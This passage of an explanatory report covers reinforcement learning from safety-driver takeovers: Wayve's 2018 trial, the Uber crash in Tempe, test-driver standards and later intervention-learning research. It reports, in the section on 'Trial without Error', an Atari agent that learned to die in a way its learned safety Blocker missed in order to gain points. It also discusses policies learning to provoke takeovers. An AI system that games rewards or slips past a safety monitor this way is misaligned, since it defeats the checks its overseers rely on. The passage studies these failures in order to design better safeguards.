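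NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* described the trial as the first use of RL on a full-sized autonomous vehicle. But the Stanford car came earlier, and Kendall and colleagues had cited it as the closest previous work.

In a blog post that New Atlas and others quoted at length, Wayve asked readers to imagine a fleet whose software starts at 95% of the quality of a human driver. Learning from takeovers might bring it to 96% after a day, 98% after a week and 99% after a month, and within a few months it might be "super-human". Wayve also suggested that the software would almost be able to handle traffic lights, roundabouts and junctions from the start.

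The experiment provides no evidence for or against that forecast, because the Twizy met none of those situations. The post did not explain how to measure a percentage of human quality or how to reach the first 95%. If going from 95% to 99% means making a fifth as many mistakes, the fleet would have to drive about five times as far for each takeover it learned from. A large enough fleet could make up for this, but the paper's warning about a weakening signal makes steady progress on that schedule doubtful.

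Smart Cities Dive repeated the forecast and linked it to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car had hit in Tempe, Arizona. Police found that the safety driver had been distracted by video on her phone. The article suggested that distraction should be less of a concern with Wayve's method because it requires the driver to be fully engaged. The driver of a Twizy that left its lane every few metres did have to stay engaged, but a driver who takes over once in two hours has much less to keep them alert.

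*Learning to Drive in a Day* ends by noting that the car had solved a simple task in half an hour and asking, echoing its title, what more could be done in a day. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, Kendall later recalled the early prototyping as "very scrappy" but called the result a real breakthrough for its time. By December 2019, Wayve had moved its development from the Twizy to a fleet of Jaguar I-PACE electric cars (Wayve, 2019).

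## The safety driver as the constraint

In Wayve's 2018 trial, the safety driver was there to keep the car's mistakes within bounds, like the cost limit in a constrained Markov decision process. But the driver did this by taking the controls, and the algorithm received only a signal that the episode had ended. This affects what the policy learns and makes the trial's safety depend on how quickly and reliably a person reacts.

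### Who enforces the limit

| Element | Constrained Markov decision process | Wayve's 2018 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Any quantity the designers choose | Forward speed |
| Cost | A separate number c at every step | None |
| Limit | A number d that the expected cost must not exceed | The driver's judgement |
| Price of a violation | A multiplier λ that the algorithm adjusts | The reward lost when the episode ends |
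| Enforcement | The algorithm changes the policy | The driver takes the controls |
| Where the limit applies | The finished policy, on average | Each drive with a driver on board |

A common way to solve a constrained problem is to maximise

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where C(π) is the policy's expected discounted cost. The *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, until the price is just high enough to make the policy comply. Wayve's algorithm had no cost to measure and therefore no such price to adjust.

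Kendall and colleagues had the driver step in when the car left its lane and could not recover. Two drivers might judge that point differently, and a tired driver might step in later than a fresh one. Each takeover entered the learning equation only as the flag that marks the end of an episode, which was also set when the car exceeded 10 km/h.

The driver could stop every departure from the lane, which is stricter than keeping the average number of departures low. But the driver protected the car only while sitting in it, whereas a cost limit is a condition the finished policy has to meet.

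### What a takeover costs the policy

Suppose the car earns the same reward v at every step. A takeover removes all the later rewards of the episode. Counted from the first missing reward, they are worth

v + γv + γ²v + … = v/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, this comes to 10v, the reward for ten steps of driving. Wayve's policy made ten decisions a second, so a takeover lost it the reward for about one second of driving, or 2.8 metres at 10 km/h.

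Wayve set this penalty for a takeover only indirectly, through the discount factor, which the engineers chose because it worked well for lane-following in their simulator. At a given speed, the penalty is the same whatever the takeover prevented, whether a collision with a hedge or with a child.

When a takeover loses so little reward, reckless driving can score better than careful driving. On a difficult stretch of road, driving at 10 km/h might lead to a takeover with probability p at each step, while driving at 5 km/h leads to none. The slow policy then has a value of 0.5v/(1 − γ), or 5v, and the fast policy has a value of v/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If p is 0.1, the fast policy's value is 5.3v, so it scores better even though the driver has to step in about once a second.

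Raising γ to 0.99 means that a takeover lowers the return by ten times as much. The fast policy then scores better only if takeovers are at least ten seconds apart on average. In a constrained problem, the designers could instead state directly how many takeovers they would accept, whatever the discount factor.

The conflict was probably mild on Wayve's road, where the car already drove slowly and could avoid takeovers by steering better. In traffic, slowing down is often the only way to avoid danger.

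### Avoiding takeovers and driving safely

A policy trained this way learns to avoid whatever makes the driver take over. If the car passes too close to a cyclist and the driver doesn't take over, the policy receives its full reward and becomes more likely to do it again. If a nervous driver brakes when the car was driving safely, the policy learns to avoid a harmless action. Wayve's undo command could remove a takeover that should not have counted, but no command could add one that the driver should have made.

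People take over for many reasons in ordinary traffic. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people whose cars had driver-assistance systems. They kept 6,206 for their analysis of lane-keeping and car-following, excluding unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted, for example, to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. An algorithm that counted every takeover as a mistake would often penalise driving that had nothing wrong with it.

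The discount factor also affects how strongly a policy avoids difficult manoeuvres, such as the right turns that worried Kendall and colleagues. With γ at 0.9, a takeover five seconds away counts for half a percent of its full penalty, so the policy has almost no incentive to choose an easier route in advance. Raising γ to 0.99 increases that share to 60%. A car in traffic has to look further ahead than Wayve's did to merge or brake in time, which also increases its incentive to avoid turns that often end in a takeover.

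The driver's presence also limited what the program could try. Wayve tuned the exploration noise partly for the driver's comfort. Each episode ended when the driver took over, so the records contained no data on what would have happened next, and the policy could not learn from them how to recover once the car was well out of its lane.

Hand-written code can also intervene and give the algorithm more information than a flag. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) used the same learning algorithm as Wayve to train simulated cars to follow other vehicles on a motorway. Their "safety cages" overrode unsafe commands and supplied an extra learning signal.

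They then tested the policies without the cages. A shallow network had 120 collisions when trained without cages and none when trained with them. A deeper network had no collisions either way, so the cages reduced collisions only for the network that could not learn to drive without them. Still, the result shows that training with a safeguard can make a policy safer even after engineers remove the safeguard.

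### How far the car travels before the driver acts

A safety driver needs time to notice a mistake, decide to act and move. If this takes 1.5 seconds, the car covers 4.2 metres at 10 km/h and 21 metres at 50 km/h before the driver intervenes. The table adds the braking distance, assuming that every car brakes at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, the rate police determined Uber's test car could reach at the site of the Tempe crash.

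| Speed | Distance in 1.5 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h (Wayve's limit) | 4.2 m | 0.4 m | 4.6 m |
| 40 km/h (Uber's test limit after the crash) | 16.7 m | 6.8 m | 23.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 10.7 m | 31.5 m |
| 72 km/h (Uber's car before the crash) | 30.0 m | 22.2 m | 52.2 m |

Steering errors leave even less room. At 10 km/h, a car that veers off by 10 degrees moves 0.7 metres sideways in 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, it moves 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane.

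The delay also weakens the training signal, because the policy makes 15 more decisions in those 1.5 seconds. At the decision that caused the problem, the later loss of reward counts for only 0.9¹⁵, or about a fifth, of its full amount, so the policy loses the equivalent of two steps of driving reward instead of ten. A driver who reacts quickly keeps the car closer to its lane and gives the policy a stronger signal. This fits Wayve's finding that ending simulated episodes early produced better policies.

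Measured reaction times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles about people taking back control from an automated car. In 1,143 real-car cases from four manufacturers, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average to react, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A larger literature survey gave an average of 2.72 seconds, with results from 0.69 to almost 20 seconds.

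A minority of people take much longer than average. Traffic also affects how long drivers take. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no distracting task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

Liang and colleagues define takeover time as starting when the car asks the driver to take control. An exploring car gives no such warning before it steers wrongly, so its driver must first notice the error. But a safety driver expects errors and keeps their hands near the wheel, while some people in these studies were reading or watching videos.

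The danger can also keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when its assistance system switched off. They calculated the *time to collision*, how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

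These were ordinary drivers, and the gap will inevitably keep closing for a while because brakes take time to slow a car. Even so, if a trial ends each episode at the takeover, the data the policy learns from may leave out the most dangerous moment.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

Reaction times matter only if the driver is paying attention. Wayve's average training episode would have lasted three to six seconds at 10 km/h, which kept the driver busy. But the gaps between takeovers grow as a policy improves.

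The US National Transportation Safety Board discusses how people supervise automation in its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes have found that people supervise automated systems less carefully than they should, which researchers call *automation complacency*. People also detect failures less well when failures are rare. Better automation can therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss the next failure, so the safety driver of a car that learns from takeovers may become less dependable just as the car's mistakes become rare.

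### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph (72 km/h) in Tempe, Arizona, while Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car hit her. The crash is evidence about safety drivers rather than RL, because nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was learning as it drove.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time it changed the classification, it ignored her earlier positions, and it never correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

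Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in apparent emergencies, because many were false alarms. If braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to act.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. The operator looked up from the centre console, where the phone was, about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. Typical takeover times fit within this window, though a slow responder could have missed it.

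The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same road. This happened even though the operator had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Other factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

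About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, who also had to label unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy.

Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

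When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph (40 km/h). It left the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. These measures protect better than a ban on phones because they do not depend entirely on one person staying alert.

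### Selecting and training test drivers

The engineering standards body SAE International publishes J3018, its guidance on road tests. Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* reported that the first version, from 2015, largely ignored the role of backup drivers. The December 2020 version, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing*, covers their training and supervision. It applies to tests on public roads with a driver in the car and excludes closed courses, so a private-road trial like Wayve's would fall outside it.

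SAE International revised J3018 to incorporate an earlier industry document, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). The consortium recommends that test drivers have at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic violation in the past three years. It also recommends that companies look for people who are interested in new technology "but not naively confident" that it will work. Training starts in the classroom and moves to a closed course, where instructors deliberately cause faults so drivers can practise responding.

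For early tests, the consortium recommends at least two people in the car so that the driver can concentrate on safety. It suggests a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline, prohibits drivers from using personal electronic devices, and calls for a system to monitor the driver's attention. It warns that drivers must stay alert for longer as failures become rarer.

Some of this advice is hard to reconcile with on-road learning. The consortium says instructors should never inject faults on public roads, but exploration noise deliberately adds small errors to the steering. It also says crews should be briefed on software updates since their last test. But Wayve's program updated its networks between episodes, and engineers cannot explain what 250 training steps change in a neural network's behavior as they could explain a change to hand-written code.

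SAE International allows real-time tuning of the driving software during a test only after qualified staff have judged that the change poses no unacceptable risk. Wayve's updates took 25 seconds, which is hardly enough time for staff to assess every new policy. They would instead have to approve the learning procedure beforehand, along with limits that hold for any policy it might produce.

A post on the Safe Autonomy blog, *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), calls the standard an excellent starting point but criticises it for including little on measuring whether a safety driver reduces risk. The post argues that test companies should monitor this. It also argues that the emergency stop and other takeover functions should meet the car industry's standard for electronic safety systems, since even an alert driver cannot help if the car does not respond.

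In July 2026, SAE International introduced a certification for individual test drivers in *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). Approved examiners test a driver's skills, and the certificate should help employers screen out applicants who cannot handle a sudden takeover. But the operator in Tempe had passed Uber's training, so a certificate cannot replace monitoring during each drive.

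### The case for a trained driver at low speed

A trained driver can be an adequate safeguard for a trial like Wayve's. A car at 10 km/h has about a fiftieth of the kinetic energy it has at 72 km/h, and it can stop within five metres even if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the driver were inattentive for three seconds, the car would travel 8 metres. The car also makes mistakes often enough to keep the driver busy, and there are few other people on a private road.

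Wayve's driver could also take over by using the pedals or the steering wheel. This requires no special skill, but the driver still needs practice in recognising when to act.

At walking or jogging pace on an empty road, most failures by the safety driver would do little harm. That is a stronger argument for the trial's safety than its record of successful takeovers. Kendall and colleagues tabulate at most 92 takeovers across their training and test runs, and mention no collision. But a driver who failed to step in properly 3% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting through 92 takeovers without a failure. So few takeovers cannot establish high reliability.

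The case weakens when the car needs to learn at ordinary speeds, or when its policy becomes good enough that the driver has little to do. A second person, attention monitoring and independent emergency braking can partly make up for the loss. They would have to work quickly, because a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds, compared with 8 metres for Wayve's car.

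## Learning from driver takeovers since 2017

Wayve's program learned from a takeover only that the episode had ended. But a driver who takes over also shows which action was unacceptable and what to do instead. Since 2017, researchers have developed algorithms that use this extra information, though they have tested most of them in simulators.

### Blocking actions in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person review each action a learning program chose in three Atari games before the game carried it out. If the action would have caused what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the program received a penalty instead of the game's reward.

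At each step, the computer stored the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After about four hours, the researchers trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions. This *Blocker* then permanently replaced the person.

Programs without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 5 deaths per thousand frames to 0.1.

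An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed after 16 million frames, when the program found a way of dying in the top right corner of the screen that the Blocker did not recognise. Dying at the right moment let the program repeat the first level and collect more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A learned safeguard therefore has to work in situations that its training data barely covers, because the policy may be rewarded for finding them.

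Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them did not work either. The programs mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, then partly forgot how bad the catastrophes were and caused more. In Pong, the program stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the researchers turned off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. A car that keeps learning may likewise need its safeguard long after it seems to have learned to avoid a danger.

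The main obstacle was the person's time:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, where the catastrophe was only a paddle moving too close to the bottom of the screen, C was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. For a program that already avoided most catastrophes, ρ would be about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days. If a good driving policy needed one takeover every two hours, collecting 120 takeovers would take 240 hours.

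Saunders and colleagues also slowed the games down so the person could check every action. A safety driver cannot check ten steering commands a second, so methods for driving have to learn from takeovers that begin after the car has started to make a mistake.

### Copying the correction

In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks and colleagues (2018) combine interventions with demonstrations, in which the person performs the task. Demonstrations can provide a reasonable starting policy, while interventions supply the recoveries that recordings of competent driving lack. They also describe a related design in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on demonstrations. That policy's actions then go into the learning program's store of experience.

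The simplest way to use an intervention is to store the person's actions and train the policy to copy them. This discards the action the person rejected and all the driving the person allowed.

### Learning values without a reward

The method in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) used all of this information and needed no hand-written reward. A person with a steering wheel and pedals supervised a simulated car. During a takeover, the computer stored the state, the person's action, the policy's proposed action and the next state. Training raised the estimated value Q of the person's action relative to the policy's. It also passed these values back to earlier decisions, much as Wayve's critic did, but without a reward term.

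As a result, situations in which the person drives acquire high values, and the policy can learn to reach them by driving badly. When trained with no penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road and failed every test. With a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, it learned to stay at its starting point. Li, Peng and Zhou attribute this to the delay before a person reacts. By the time the person takes over, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty falls on the correction.

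Their solution was to charge a cost only at the first step of a takeover and to base it on how much the two actions differ:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the policy's action and the person's action)

Each action combines steering with acceleration or braking, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The cost is 0 if the policy's arrow and the person's point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, so it is low for a policy that is already doing roughly the right thing. But the cost doesn't depend on the arrows' length. If the policy brakes gently while the person brakes hard, and neither steers, the cost is 0, and the policy can learn to brake harder only from the value estimates.

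Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for about 8,300 of them. After training, the policy reached its destination in 83% of test drives on new simulated roads. A standard RL algorithm with a hand-written reward succeeded in 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,760 collisions in training. The supervised car averaged 30 collisions with vehicles or obstacles during training, or one every 100 seconds. People may be more careful in a real car, but that collision rate would rule out training this way on a public road.

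Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, replaced the relative comparison with fixed targets. For each stored step of a takeover, training minimises

[Q(s, a_person) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_policy) + 1]²

This pushes the value of the person's action towards 1 and the rejected action's value towards −1. Training also passes these values back to earlier decisions, as in Li, Peng and Zhou's method. Without this second step, the success rate in the test below fell from 86% to 22%.

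Peng and colleagues considered giving the person's action a reward of 1 and the rejected action a reward of −1 instead. But the car never carries out the rejected action, so there is no next state from which to calculate its long-term value. If only the person's actions earned a reward, the policy would again learn to provoke takeovers.

Half of each training batch came from takeovers, so that ordinary driving would not outnumber the rare corrections. The policy added no exploration noise because participants found a jittery car tiring to supervise. In the CARLA driving simulator, this version completed 73% of test drives, compared with 20% for a version that chose its actions partly at random.

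The table shows the researchers' comparison in MetaDrive, the simulator Li, Peng and Zhou had used. This time the person took over with a keyboard.

| Method | Use of takeovers | Steps of human driving | Collisions in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | Copies the person's actions | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| Intervention weighted regression | Copies, with extra weight on takeovers | 35,800 | 52 | 46.5% |
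| Copilot method | Ranks the person's action above the policy's | 19,200 | 130 | 13.9% |
| Proxy value propagation | Sets the two values to 1 and −1 | 14,600 | 77 | 85.7% |

The copilot method scored 83% in its own paper and 14% here. Peng was a lead researcher on both, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the difference. The keyboard may have affected the result. The individual supervisor may have too, since the researchers repeated the experiments with people only a few times at most. The large gap between copying and proxy value propagation is encouraging, but a comparison this sensitive to its conditions can't show which method would work best in a car.

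### Deciding how far to trust the person

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, kept the reward and added human guidance to it. The computer stores the usual state, action, reward and next state, plus a flag showing whether the person was in control. The critic learns from whichever action the car carried out. For steps that the person drove, training also pulls the actor towards the person's action by minimising

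−Q(s, a) + ω[a_person − π(s)]²

The weight ω determines how much the person's example counts. It is zero if the critic rates the person's action no higher than the policy's. If the critic rates it higher by Δ, the weight in episode k is λᵏ(e^Δ − 1), where λ is slightly below 1. With Δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.65 at the start and 0.24 after 100 episodes. The person's influence therefore fades as training continues. The critic's comparison can filter out clumsy corrections, but early in training the critic is still learning and may rate good ones too low.

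In driving-simulator experiments with 40 people, the car had to change lanes and overtake repeatedly. With human guidance, training episodes lasted an average of 85 steps before the car crashed or finished, compared with 64 for RL alone. Final performance was about the same whether people intervened in 15% or 25% of steps, and people found the lower rate less tiring.

Wu and colleagues concluded, on weak evidence, that the supervisors needed no particular expertise. Policies guided by proficient participants earned an average reward of −0.21, compared with −0.48 for those guided by less proficient participants. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

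In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the same group trained on human actions more often when the critic scored them well above the policy's own actions. They also penalised the first step of each takeover as heavily as a crash. They ran the finished policy on a robotic vehicle's onboard computer, which controlled a simulated car over a wireless link, so the test covered the hardware and the connection but not driving on a road.

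### Training on takeover records after the drive

More recent work uses takeovers to train *end-to-end* driving models, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Engineers retrain the model after collecting records, so it does not change while it drives.

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based program as the supervisor in the CARLA simulator. The program had access to the exact position of everything in the simulation and took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed too much from the model's. The computer stored the sensor data and the commands from both the program and the model.

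The model first learned to imitate the supervisor's commands. A second stage, *preference optimisation*, made the supervisor's command more probable relative to the one the model favoured. The researchers then collected new takeovers with the improved model and repeated the process. Success on 220 test routes rose from 25% to 41%. The gains levelled off after four rounds, with the model still well below the supervisor's 83%.

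*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of supervisor but also trained on the last second before each takeover. In that second the supervisor had not yet acted, so there was no correct steering command to copy. The model describes its next manoeuvre in words before driving, so the researchers could use a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision" as the training target. After further RL in reconstructed takeover scenes, the model's average time to collision was 12% longer than the starting model's.

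### Late, unnecessary and missing takeovers

Unlike rule-based supervisors, real drivers react inconsistently. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each record covers the 30 seconds before and after the takeover. About 36% of the original takeovers involved navigation, such as missing a turn.

If a street cleaner steps into the car's path and the driver swerves at the last moment, the recorded path contains the model's mistake followed by the driver's late correction. A model that copies this path learns to swerve late, so Ren and colleagues created versions in which the correction starts 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. These versions can also be wrong, for example on a sharply curved ramp, where turning early can take the car off the road. They therefore added the model's own planned paths and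 random variations of them, which also provide alternatives when the driver had no need to intervene.

A separate network scores all the candidates. It learns to give higher scores to paths close to those recorded in normal driving and after takeovers. For the six seconds before a takeover, it learns to lower the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives. If another path scores clearly higher, that path replaces the recorded one as the training target.

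The researchers tested the models on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real drives. The original model passed 70.9%, a model that copied the takeovers passed 75.3%, and their own version passed 81.6%. Copying made the model slightly worse when other cars cut in, which fits the concern that unnecessary or late takeovers can damage existing skills. Their method replaced only about a third of the targets before takeovers. A version that replaced 78% of the targets during automated driving scored about two points lower, so it was worth keeping much of the recorded driving.

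The improvement is substantial, but the other vehicles in these scenes repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the tests could not show whether earlier braking or swerving would cause trouble for nearby drivers.

Missing takeovers remain a problem, as they were for Wayve's program. Ren and colleagues' scoring network learns from uneventful automated driving, and Peng and colleagues' method treats driving that the person allowed as acceptable.

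Corrections can also teach a policy to drive too cautiously. People usually rescued Li, Peng and Zhou's simulated car by slowing it down, and the trained policies drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an alternative that penalises the start of a takeover without assuming that the person's correction was good. This reduces the damage from poor corrections but makes the timing of the takeover matter even more.

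### Whether any policy learns on public roads

None of these studies shows a policy changing while it drives on a public road. The policies that updated during driving did so in simulators, and Ren and colleagues' model learned from public-road records after the drives.

Some projects alternate between driving and training. In field tests reported in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a vehicle drove nine rounds with an expert ready to take over, and its driving policy was retrained after each round. When another vehicle cut across its path, the expert usually stopped abruptly. The policy eventually learned to go around behind the other vehicle instead, so it was not limited to copying the expert.

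*DTCCL* (2025) describes a shorter cycle for autonomous buses. After each disengagement, cloud computers generate safe and unsafe variations of the situation and update the planner without human supervision. In experiments on urban bus routes, this improved planning performance by 49% compared with retraining on the records alone. But if nobody reviews the updates, a badly timed takeover could influence the next version of the planner before anyone notices. Ren and colleagues propose sending their retrained models to customers' cars as over-the-air updates, which would let engineers test each frozen version first.

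## Wayve's move to imitation and learned simulators

After the lane-following trial, Wayve looked for ways to teach a car without letting it make beginner's mistakes on a road. In 2018 the company trained policies in two kinds of simulator, one learned from recordings and one built by its engineers. By 2019 its cars were copying human drivers in city traffic.

### Practising inside a prediction

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what the car would sense next, given what it senses now and an action. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview from autumn 2025, Kendall recalled that Wayve first put this approach on the road in 2018. The model had 100,000 parameters and predicted an image of only 30 by 3 pixels.

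According to Packt Hub, Wayve recorded driving in Cambridge in sunny weather and, as in the Twizy trial, trained a variational autoencoder to compress the images. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then learned to predict the next compressed image from the current one and the car's action. Wayve trained the policy on sequences these networks generated.

This was still RL, but the exploration took place on a server. Wayve could run many simulated drives at once without a car. The recordings supplied the scenarios, so engineers did not have to write them. Because the simulator was a neural network, the program could also calculate how a slightly different action would change the predicted outcome and adjust the policy accordingly.

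The car reportedly coped with rain as well, though Packt Hub gives no distances or takeover counts to compare with the Twizy's. Packt Hub is too optimistic in repeating the argument that a simulator learned from real data leaves no major gap between simulation and reality. If the recordings contain few cars heading for a hedge, the model has little data for predicting what happens next, and the policy may learn from a wrong prediction.

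### From a cartoon road to a real one

In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) moved a Wayve policy from an engineered simulator to a real car. The policy learned by imitation rather than RL. It imitated a simple program that had access to the simulated car's exact distance from the middle of the lane. Random noise pushed the simulated car off its line, so the data contained the recoveries that human recordings lack. The team noted that doing this on a real road would have meant dangerous swerving.

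The simulated roads looked like a cartoon, so the researchers trained an image translator alongside the policy. Two encoders, one for simulated pictures and one for real ones, compressed them into the same kind of code, which decoders could turn into a picture in either style. Training penalised any change in a picture after it was translated into the other style and back. The steering network took only this code as input, so it could learn from simulated steering commands and then drive from real pictures. The roughly 58,000 real pictures used in training had no steering commands.

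The team tested the policy at 10 km/h on a 250-metre private road. It was probably the road used in the Twizy test, since driving straight got equally far in both. The table also gives each policy's average steering error on real recordings, on a scale where 1 is the maximum steering angle. The balanced error gives equal weight to eight ranges of steering angle.

| Policy | Average error | Balanced error | Metres per intervention |
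|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 |
| Simulator policy, used directly | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 |
| Real pictures translated for the simulator policy | 0.261 | 0.234 | 10 |
| Policy trained on translated simulator pictures | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 |
| Policy with matched image features | 0.032 | 0.071 | 15 |
| Bewley and colleagues' policy | 0.081 | 0.087 | none in 3 km |

Driving straight had the lowest average error because people steer straight most of the time. The policy with the lowest balanced error still needed a takeover every 28 metres, so choosing by either measure would have missed the one policy that could drive the road.

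The three kilometres were twelve laps of a single road, and the other policies got only one lap each, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The team also drove on side streets in Cambridge when they were free of other traffic. The car followed its lane when the translation was right, but the safety driver had to take over when the translator turned a car into a footpath.

### Copying thirty hours of city driving

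In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) stopped using a simulator and trained their models on recordings of human driving. Eight drivers recorded 27.2 hours over 613 km of city streets, on routes they chose themselves. The researchers used a separate 3.4 hours of recordings by one driver to compare the trained models before testing them on the road.

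Plain imitation has trouble at a junction, because the same picture can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither. *Conditional* imitation adds a route command, so the network learns a different response for each command. The command also supplied the destination that the Twizy's reward had lacked.

The network predicted a short plan for the next second, made up of a current value y and a rate of change m, for both speed and steering. Training minimised

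sum over n of γ^Δₙ (y + mΔₙ − aₙ)²

where aₙ is what the person did Δₙ seconds later. Here γ gives less weight to errors further ahead and has nothing to do with rewards. If the person slowed from 5 to 3 metres per second over one second, and the network predicted y = 5 and m = −1, the error at the end of that second would be 1 metre per second.

Most recordings show a car going straight or standing still. In Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019), the company explained that a network trained naively on such data drives straight at the average speed. Hawke and colleagues therefore divided the steering range into bins and weighted each frame by

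(width of its bin) ÷ (number of frames in its bin)

Suppose near-straight steering covers a tenth of the range and fills half the frames, while sharp turns cover half the range and fill a tenth of the frames. Each sharp-turn frame then counts 25 times as much as each near-straight one. The researchers balanced speeds within each bin in the same way.

Thirty hours is too little to learn what streets look like in all light and weather, so the team first trained the vision part of the network on public research datasets to label objects and estimate distances. They then froze that part and trained the rest to drive.

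Information about motion caused a different problem. A network that receives the current speed can predict the next speed well by repeating the current one, but then a stationary car never starts. Hawke and colleagues randomly corrupted the motion signal during training so that the network could use it without depending on it.

### The 35 kilometres of tests

The cars drove two test routes of about a kilometre each, in both directions. Neither was recorded as a route for training, although the training recordings overlapped with some sections. A safety driver judged when to step in, and an attempt ended after five interventions.

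| Model | Distance | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 5,113 m | 222 |
| Three cameras | 5,811 m | 306 |
| Three cameras and motion | 5,313 m | 253 |
| One camera, 75% of the data | 2,777 m | 154 |
| One camera, 50% of the data | 2,624 m | 67 |
| One camera, 25% of the data | 926 m | 44 |
| One camera, vision fine-tuned afterwards | 1,591 m | 177 |
| One camera, pretrained vision not frozen | 260 m | 26 |
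| One camera, no pretraining | 823 m | 30 |

These distances add up to 25 km. The first three models drove another 9 km behind a pace car that occasionally stopped, so the 35 km that Wayve advertised is the combined distance of nine models.

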